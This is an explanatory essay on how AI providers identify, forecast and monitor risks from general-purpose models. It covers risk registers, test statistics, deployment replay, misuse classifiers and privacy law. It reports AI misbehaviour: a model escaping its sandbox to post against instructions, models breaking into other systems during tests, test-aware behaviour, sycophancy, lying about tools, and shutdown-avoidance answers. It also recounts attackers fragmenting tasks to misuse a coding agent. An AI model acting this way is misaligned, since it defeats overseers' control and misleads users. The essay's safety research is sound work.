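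The essay is also older than most of today's agents. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, models broke into other organisations' systems during tests without any criminal asking them to. A provider that thought only about misuse would not have listed this risk.

### Working back from a few severe harms

A provider can start with the worst harms rather than fill in all 30,000 cases. It can then work backward through the events that would have to lead to each one, until it reaches something the model could contribute. Engineers draw this as a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event to its root causes, or as a fishbone diagram, with the event as the head of the fish and the possible causes as its bones.

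Wang and colleagues describe such a chain for biological weapons. Someone forms a malicious intention and finds a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a pathogen's genome, makes a live organism from the data, cultures and tests it, and releases it. Language models could speed up early work such as reviewing the literature and designing experiments, but the later steps still require materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

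A provider that works backwards through this chain can ignore most differences between products. An app that writes children's stories matters only if someone can get advanced biology knowledge from it, and the provider can then treat it as another route to that knowledge.

Starting from severe harms and looking for routes to each takes far less work than assessing every case in the full grid. Suppose the provider picks 8 severe harms and finds 15 plausible routes to each, giving 120 scenarios. Spending ten working days on each scenario would take 1,200 days, or about five and a half person-years. Each scenario would still get ten times as much time as a case in the full grid.

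The numbers are invented, and the saving is real only if the provider has picked the right harms. People who start from harms they already fear will mostly find new ways those harms could happen. Ziosi and colleagues also pass on a warning that fishbone diagrams are poor at showing causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between companies. They describe newer methods that start from both the model's capabilities and the harm, and a quantitative approach that researchers have applied to nine models of cyber risk.

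Providers could already list risks more thoroughly than they do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and many leading companies' safety frameworks cover a model's capabilities and tendencies more systematically than how and where people will use it. They class both gaps as shortcomings in implementation, meaning that experts broadly agree on what to do. Unprecedented events are harder to deal with, and for these they think traditional risk management itself suits AI poorly.

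### The triage assistant, listed both ways

A provider that goes through its model's uses one by one will eventually reach triage by nurses whose clinical software includes the model. Using the HAZOP guidewords and talking to an emergency nurse, an analyst could soon find that the model may rate an urgent case too low, that it may swamp doctors by rating too many cases as urgent, and that busy staff will stop checking its ratings.

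The analyst would probably not find out that the model generally underrates heart attacks in women. A second person would be looking at telephone advice lines and a third at health insurance. Each might notice a small weakness, but nobody would realise that it was the same fault.

Working backwards, the provider would start with an event such as "patients with heart attacks wait too long in hundreds of hospitals". Those hospitals must have something in common, most obviously the model and the cloud host. The provider would soon think to compare how the model rates men's and women's symptoms. It would also consider that the cloud service could fail everywhere at once, a possibility that an analyst who studied one emergency department might easily overlook.

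But the provider would get this far only if delayed treatment in many hospitals was on its list of severe harms. It could easily miss a smaller harm, for example if patients who describe their pain in a second language wait ten minutes longer on average. A fishbone diagram also has no good place for a loop, such as when the assistant works well, so the hospital employs fewer nurses, the remaining nurses have less time to check its ratings, and more errors get through.

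Neither method would reveal that one software firm had instructed its assistant to keep the urgent queue short, because the firm made that decision after the model's release and may never have told anyone. The provider can foresee that some customer will write instructions that sacrifice caution for speed. It can warn against this in the documentation and test how easily such an instruction shifts the model's ratings. A provider can therefore identify kinds of use and kinds of mistake before release, but not the choices of a particular customer.

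### What "reasonably foreseeable" demands

The law does not expect a provider to foresee everything. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system as use outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition is somewhat circular, but it means providers should plan for ordinary, predictable human weakness, such as a nurse who stops checking after two hundred correct ratings. Because the standard is what one could reasonably foresee, a provider can't excuse itself by showing that it never considered the possibility.

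That definition concerns systems. For models, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". According to the precautionary recital in the Code's safety chapter (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page), providers should extrapolate from current adoption rates and the direction of research when they identify risks. So a provider whose customers mostly use its model for chat can't assume that they still will in a year.

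The chapter also requires providers to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as providers explain their assumptions. It can turn out to be wrong even if the provider made it carefully.

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that even when a provider can predict the field in which people will use its model, the model's complexity probably makes specific outcomes unforeseeable, and that the law seldom holds anyone liable for what they could not foresee. Their argument matters most in deciding who pays damages after something has gone wrong, and even then courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The Code's duty to look for risks applies earlier and is easier to fulfil, because a provider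 that carries out a proper assessment can meet it even if it misses a harm.

It is hard to judge afterwards whether an assessment was proper, because people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). Suppose a provider's register contains 200 independent scenarios, each with a 1% chance of happening within a year. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If one does, investigators will ask why the provider paid it so little attention, although beforehand there was no reason to pick it out from the other 199.

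The register may even count against the provider, because it proves that somebody had thought of the harm. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise listing only a few vague scenarios, which would make the register of little use. The best protection is probably a dated register that shows the assumptions and the whole ranking of scenarios, provided that investigators read all of it. They can then judge whether the ranking made sense when the provider wrote it.

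### Fairness, where the harm depends on the use

Some harms barely exist until someone uses a model for a particular purpose. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the example of unfair treatment to ask what the law can require before anyone knows the context in which a model will be used.

A list of risks can separate harms in the model, in the system around it and in society. Speech recognition, for example, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it to produce transcripts, these mistakes can enter the official record and affect a judgment. If many courts do so, these speakers as a group may have worse access to justice. The developer can measure the error rate before release, but whether anyone loses a case because of it depends on how the court checks its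 transcripts.

Raman and colleagues think that general requirements, such as removing bias in advance or making a model select people from different groups at similar rates, don't work for general-purpose models. A model "de-biased" so that it never produces racist language may no longer be useful for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. Researchers also don't understand well how bias in a pre-trained model carries over into the products that companies build on it, so a rule about the model may not help the people it was meant to protect.

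They would instead require the parties to collect and disclose information. Providers should disclose which companies use their models and in which fields, and should fund research into which biases remain after further training. The companies that build or use the products should disclose what the products are used for and how they personalise answers. These companies should also evaluate the products before and after release, with data from real use as well as artificial test cases.

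A provider may need to list unfair treatment in its risk register without giving a probability. The entry can state that the model may rate some groups of patients differently, give the gap between men and women if the provider has measured one, and add that the provider does not know how hospitals check the ratings. The software firm could act on this entry even though it does not rank the risk.

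Raman and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing a problem does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. They also note that to find out whether a product treats groups differently, a company may have to record which groups its users belong to, which can put people such as non-citizens at greater risk of surveillance.

### Rules made for single-purpose AI

This difficulty seldom arose under older AI rules because they covered systems that had one task. Tools that screen job applicants, tenants or borrowers all help someone make a decision about a person, so lawmakers could ask the same questions about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation for each tool. The developer and the customer often built the tool together, and both knew roughly what could go wrong.

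Wang and colleagues show that some of these rules fit general-purpose models poorly. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, covered AI that generates content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That makes sense for a credit score, which a system calculates from income, past debts and similar data, but hardly for an essay by a chatbot. Impact assessments before release have a similar problem when they assume that the developer knows how the model will be used. If lawmakers instead write one rule for all uses of a general-purpose model, they have to rely on what those uses share, such as the computing power that went into training. Wang and colleagues call the results "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

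They would rather regulate uses and consequences. They accept rules based on a model's technical properties only where rules on use are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the rule's benefits outweigh its harms.

These conditions are also a fair guide to which risks a provider should list in detail. Biological weapons fit them well, because a rule on use comes too late once someone has released a pathogen. Harmful manipulation is less clear, because so much depends on the product. Triage fits them poorly, because a health regulator can inspect the finished assistant. For triage, the provider would help most by giving the firm a short, honest list of the model's known weaknesses to use in its own, much more detailed assessment.

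## Predicting from tests how a model will behave in use

A risk register lists what could go wrong, but before release a provider has little besides tests to judge how often it will. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, that most such tests take place in controlled environments that cannot account for what happens in real use. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same description of chest pain might get a correct rating in the test and a wrong one a week later. In the triage example, the software firm adds instructions and patient records that the provider's testers never saw, and patients type in fragments or in a second language.

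Real tasks may also last much longer than tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company first gave only to its own staff. In one exercise, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, their internal chat service, but the task's public rules called for submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at that point, and a ten-minute test of this one would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI paused access because its existing tests had missed such behaviour, and wrote new tests based on the incidents.

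### Thirty thousand clean tests

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

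After 30,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the provider would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of traffic. Whether 10,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on how serious they are, which could range from a clumsy sentence to a missed heart attack.

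The rule holds only if the test requests are a random sample of what users will send. Suppose 1% of real requests come from patients writing in a second language, the tests included no such requests, and the model fails on a tenth of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.1%, or 100,000 failures a day, ten times the supposed upper limit. The tests must also be independent. A tester who writes 300 questions and rewords each one a hundred times has 30,000 tests but covers only 300 topics.

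Tests that are harder than real use don't show how often a model will make errors in real use. In the GPT-5.4 system card, its safety report on the model, OpenAI gives error rates for a set of deliberately difficult conversations and warns that they "are not representative of average production traffic". Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but multiplying its error rate by the number of daily users would not give a reliable estimate of daily errors.

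### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers can learn more from each question by asking it many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With randomness on and 10,000 answers drawn for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

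Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this effect to predict failures that had not yet happened (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). For each query they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal when tried once, even if one would produce the behaviour once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers tried to forecast the highest probability among many more queries than they had tested.

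They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n queries should lie roughly where S(ψ) = 1/n, so they can solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor.

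For example, a provider might test 1,000 queries and find the first two values in this table, which are invented. The exponent of the probability shrinks by a quarter from the first value to the second, from 8 to 6. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by another quarter at each step, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
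| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 30,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 | forecast |

The provider would probably have seen no harmful answers in its tests, but it could expect one of the next 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once in every 2,400 times it was asked.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on Claude models. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too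 low 72% of the time. This is an advantage because a provider that relies on a forecast that is too low may release a model it should have held back.

In a second experiment, closer to deployment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a downstream provider gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, gain it power or keep it from being shut down. They forecast the highest probability of such an answer with an average error of 0.05. The error was 0.14 in the cases where a provider needs a forecast, those in which no prompt in the test had yet made the bad answer more likely than the good one. A provider could use this approach to explore instructions its customers might write, although a model's multiple-choice answers may differ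 from its behavior in a real product.

The method has several limits. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, because this takes little compute, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller trial with full answers, they predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. The forecasts also depend on a line fitted to ten points, which makes them sensitive to chance. They were tested over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million requests a day takes five. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but did not check. Most importantly, the forecasts, like the 3/n rule, depend on the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

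Angell and colleagues found that small differences in how a request is worded can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong if real users phrase their requests differently from the testers.

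The researchers also reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave such answers more readily, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions, not on conversations.

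In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long answers. They did this without using the models' weights and with as few as 200 queries. But they built their prompts from random numbers and warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

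The most realistic test queries are those that people have already sent to an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The company takes ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and automatically removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about completed work. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the results with the forecast from the earlier test.

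Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results. The table shows the rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something.

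| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases studied, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older test set of difficult conversations.

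For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, and usually less accurate in the others. A provider doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so replay's advantage in those categories is still a good reason to use it, though its forecasts are rough.

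The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Much of the mismatch is an engineering problem, and they have since fixed what they think was its main cause.

Tools are harder to simulate because an agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers, and a provider can't let an untested model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model generate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use. A third model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. But the sessions came from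 OpenAI's own employees, and the company had all the code for them, which it would rarely have for a customer's systems.

Replay can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Reviewers may also overlook a new kind of failure that appears only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that their review would reliably notice a new kind after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new failures with rates above about 0.003%, roughly seven times the limit that the 3/n rule alone would give.

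People outside the company can use the method too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to AI agents, which hardly existed when those conversations took place.

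OpenAI has made replay part of its safety review before release, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For deployment-level risks, replay's main weakness is the choice of conversations. The study's sample excluded conversations from business accounts and from the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the models. A triage assistant's conversations would come through the API, so none would be in the sample. The software firm could run its own replay before switching to a new model if the hospital let it keep past conversations.

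### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replay is that the conversations don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The tests were often recognizable from their format, for example when a question read like one from an exam.

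This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it behaves differently during one. Williams and colleagues also examined its reasoning while it worked. In tests for deception and cheating, it reasoned about how its work would be overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of such evaluations.

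If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 30,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit only on its failure rate in tests, and the rate in use could be much higher. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't fix this. In replayed conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use, so the results are easier to trust. But a provider can't study every severe risk by replaying conversations. To find out whether a model would resist being shut down, testers usually have to stage a situation that no customer has yet produced, and the model may notice that it is staged.

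### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A provider can test a model on real users and still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and that the small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it.

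Some of the expert testers who try out each OpenAI model in conversation thought this model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between good test results and the testers' vague unease, and it relied on the test results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about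 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's trial missed this failure because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The 3/n rule has little to do with it, since the failure was not rare, and the trial users were real. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse. Harm from flattery may also take weeks to develop, which a short trial can't show.

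Replay would have exposed the problem only if the graders had looked for sycophancy, and even then the forecast might have been too low. In 2026, Williams and colleagues looked for a related problem, answers that encourage emotional reliance, and their forecast for GPT-5.4 was a third of the real rate.

OpenAI could reverse the update within days because it ran the model itself and received users' complaints directly. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over such problems, even if other measurements look good. These changes should help catch sycophancy in future models, but should help less with problems nobody has identified yet.

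### Which risks a provider can estimate alone

A provider with a large chat service can estimate how often common kinds of misbehaviour will occur there, usually to within a factor of five. For a known type of dangerous request, it can forecast roughly how many attempts it would take before one succeeds, as long as it can guess how people will phrase them. It can also measure some weaknesses that matter in other companies' products. For example, it can test whether its model underrates heart attacks in women by writing pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex and comparing the ratings. It can do this without a hospital, though doctors would have to help write the cases.

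The provider will find it harder to estimate how often the finished triage assistant gives a wrong rating, because that depends on the software firm's instructions and on what patients type. Unless the firm or the hospital shares these, the provider can only test the model with instructions and messages it has made up, and it won't know how much these differ from the real ones.

Even a perfect estimate of how often the assistant gives wrong ratings wouldn't show how many patients come to harm, because that also depends on how many mistakes the nurses catch. Suppose the assistant rates 1 in 200 urgent cases too low. If nurses catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, 1 in 2,000 urgent patients waits too long. If tired nurses catch only half, 1 in 400 does. The model is the same in both cases, so testing it can't reveal this difference. Rao and colleagues class such questions as "human factors",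 one of six kinds of monitoring after release, and note that the way people and AI systems influence each other is difficult to capture even after release. The hospital can measure how often its nurses correct the assistant, but to count the mistakes they miss, it also has to find out what happened to the patients who were told to wait.

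## Monitoring use on the provider's own service

A provider that runs its own chat service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude.ai, can see what people type because every conversation passes through its servers. Monitoring after release is therefore most likely to work on these services. But Rao and colleagues, who drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts, found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring were only starting to emerge.

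### From a message to a ban

Suppose the criminal group from the ransomware scenario opens an account on a general chat service. One member asks for an email, written as if from a clinic's IT department, telling staff to install an update.

The service logs each message, the model's answer, the account and the time. A classifier, usually a small model trained to recognise prohibited content, then scores the exchange. It has to be fast and use little compute because it runs on every exchange. If the score is high enough, the service can block the answer immediately or pass the conversation to a larger model for a slower check. For example, an email may look like ordinary office correspondence on its own, but the larger model can read the whole conversation, including an earlier question about how to disguise a program as an update.

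A person reviews conversations that still look suspicious. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, reports that a small number of designated staff at the company may read them in a secure environment. The reviewer decides whether the user broke the rules and what to do, which can range from nothing to a warning, a ban or, in rare cases, a report to the police.

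If the same kind of request keeps getting through, the provider can also change the filters or the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. The group can get around a ban by opening another account. Changing the model affects every user, though, including the clinic's real IT department, which also has to write to staff about updates.

### Why most first alarms are false

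Suppose the service handles a billion conversations and 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are harmful. The classifier detects 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The second check also detects 95% of the harmful conversations it receives, and it wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented but not pessimistic.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
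|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,500 | about 1,000,000 | 0.94% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 9,025 | about 10,000 | 47% |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations, but more than 99% of its flags are false because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones.

Odds make it easier to see why a second check helps so much. Before any check, the odds that a conversation is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. Each flag multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.95/0.001 = 950 for the classifier and 0.95/0.01 = 95 for the second check:

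(1/100,000) × 950 × 95 ≈ 0.9

Odds of 0.9 to 1 are a probability of about 47%. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, reading everything the classifier flags would take about 84,000 hours. Reading what remains after the second check would take about 1,600 hours, roughly one person's working year. But the second check drops 475 harmful conversations that the classifier had caught, in addition to the 500 that the classifier missed.

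The multiplication is valid only if the two checks' errors are independent. Both may wrongly flag the same harmless text, such as a crime novel. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of the classifier's false alarms rather than 1%, about 100,000 harmless conversations would remain, and only 8% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two models trained on similar data could easily have this problem, so a provider should test the second check on conversations the first has already flagged rather than on a fresh sample.

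The rarity of the misuse matters just as much. Suppose the provider is looking for people about to commit a mass killing, and ten in a billion conversations come from such people. Among those billion conversations, the same two checks would find nine of the ten, along with 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to pick out the nine by reading, and many of the harmless ones would have been flagged because they also contain something violent.

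Providers can detect misuse better by looking at accounts instead of single conversations. Several flags on one account would be strong evidence of misuse if false alarms fell at random, because a harmless user with 100 conversations would then have well under a one-in-5,000 chance of three or more false alarms. In practice the evidence is weaker, because some harmless users, such as a crime novelist, will be flagged every week.

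### Finding patterns nobody specified

A classifier looks for harms that somebody has already defined. Anthropic built Clio to find the others, or at least the ones that many people have in common. It works upward from the conversations, in several steps:

1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its language or a short description of the task, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters around central points (the k-means method).
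3. A model examines samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The system drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.
5. The remaining clusters go into a hierarchy, which an analyst can explore on a map.

In one run, Clio grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one by one would have found no violation. Staff investigated, found a network of automated accounts producing spam, and banned it. They also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and a group that used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play.

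Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to measure Clio's accuracy. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for sorting by topic, but the test doesn't measure how much abuse Clio finds, because the researchers didn't include any abuse in the data. A run on 100,000 conversations costs under $50.

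In Anthropic's own audit of 5,000 conversations, Clio's final summaries contained no private information. The audit counted as private anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 people. But Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply because Clio produces free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from the summaries.

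Deleting small clusters can hide rare abuse from safety teams. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster too small to keep. In a sample of a million conversations, a type of abuse that occurs in one in 100,000 would appear about ten times, so the system would delete its cluster. Anthropic therefore switches off both the size limits and the final privacy audit when it runs Clio for safety, and authorised staff can trace those results back to individual accounts. The published audit covers the version of Clio that protects privacy best, not the one used to catch abusers.

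Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the company's classifiers. A model gave conversations a "concern score" from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about an uncensored novel with extreme violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

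These percentages show that mistakes tend to occur together, which is evidence against the assumption that two checks fail independently. They are not detection rates, because some conversations in the clusters are probably harmless and the standard of comparison was a model's judgment.

Clio can't find an isolated extreme case, because it only finds patterns across many conversations. It also can't prove that something is absent. It analyses only what people type, so if patients asked the chat service about chest pain, Clio could show that thousands did, and perhaps that women described it differently from men, but not which patients had a heart attack.

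Later work adapted this method. Anthropic's Economic Index (2025) uses Clio to track the kinds of work people do with Claude. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers so that no researcher had to read the messages. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google designed *Urania* (2025) to provide differential privacy, a formal guarantee that Clio lacks. Urania adds enough randomness that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. That is reassuring for a patient, but it also hides any single dangerous user, so it suits research on usage better than enforcement.

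### What the misuse reports contain

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of the abuse they have stopped. These are the best public evidence that monitoring finds anything serious.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 documented a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and extort them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, described how a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. The attackers split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities.

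OpenAI's October 2026 account covered political influence operations. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, where the local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

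Monitoring can catch organised groups, even skilled ones, but often catches them late. The extortionist had already reached 17 victims, and the Russian claims were already circulating. Investigators could also see only part of each operation in the conversations, because the rest took place in newspapers, on social media and on the victims' computers. They need evidence from outside the chat service to establish that a front organisation exists or that an article reached readers.

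The companies choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to prefer those that make them look competent. A reader can't tell whether the operators would have managed just as well without ChatGPT, or whether they moved to another model after the ban. Above all, the reports cover only the abuse that the companies found, so if the number of cases doubles in a year, there may be twice as much abuse, or the company may have hired more investigators.

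A provider could estimate how many harmful conversations it misses, but it would have to read a great many conversations to do so. In the example above, 975 harmful conversations got past the checks, about one in a million of those that reviewers never saw. A team reading unflagged conversations at random would need to read about three million for a 95% chance of finding even one. The team would find more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, but it would still miss harms that the classifier does not recognize at all.

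A provider can also estimate how much abuse it misses by checking cases reported by outsiders against its own records. Suppose the police, journalists and users report 50 cases, and the provider's systems had already flagged 30 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 60%. The estimate is too high if outsiders tend to notice the same careless abusers as the provider's systems do, and no estimate of this kind includes abuse that nobody has noticed. Still, even a rough estimate would be better evidence of the quality of monitoring than another account of a successful ban.

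### Privacy as a competing duty

Monitoring means that a company, and sometimes a person who works for it, examines messages that users thought nobody would read. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is therefore in tension with the duty to monitor. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a provider has to comply with both.

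Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes, must limit it to what those purposes require, and may not keep it longer than necessary. Article 9 generally prohibits processing data about health, political opinions or sexual orientation unless one of a list of exceptions applies. A provider can argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, but it must then weigh that interest against the users' interests, and a legitimate interest does not by itself satisfy Article 9. A classifier that runs on every message will process some health data, and the provider can't exclude the messages that contain it without first identifying them.

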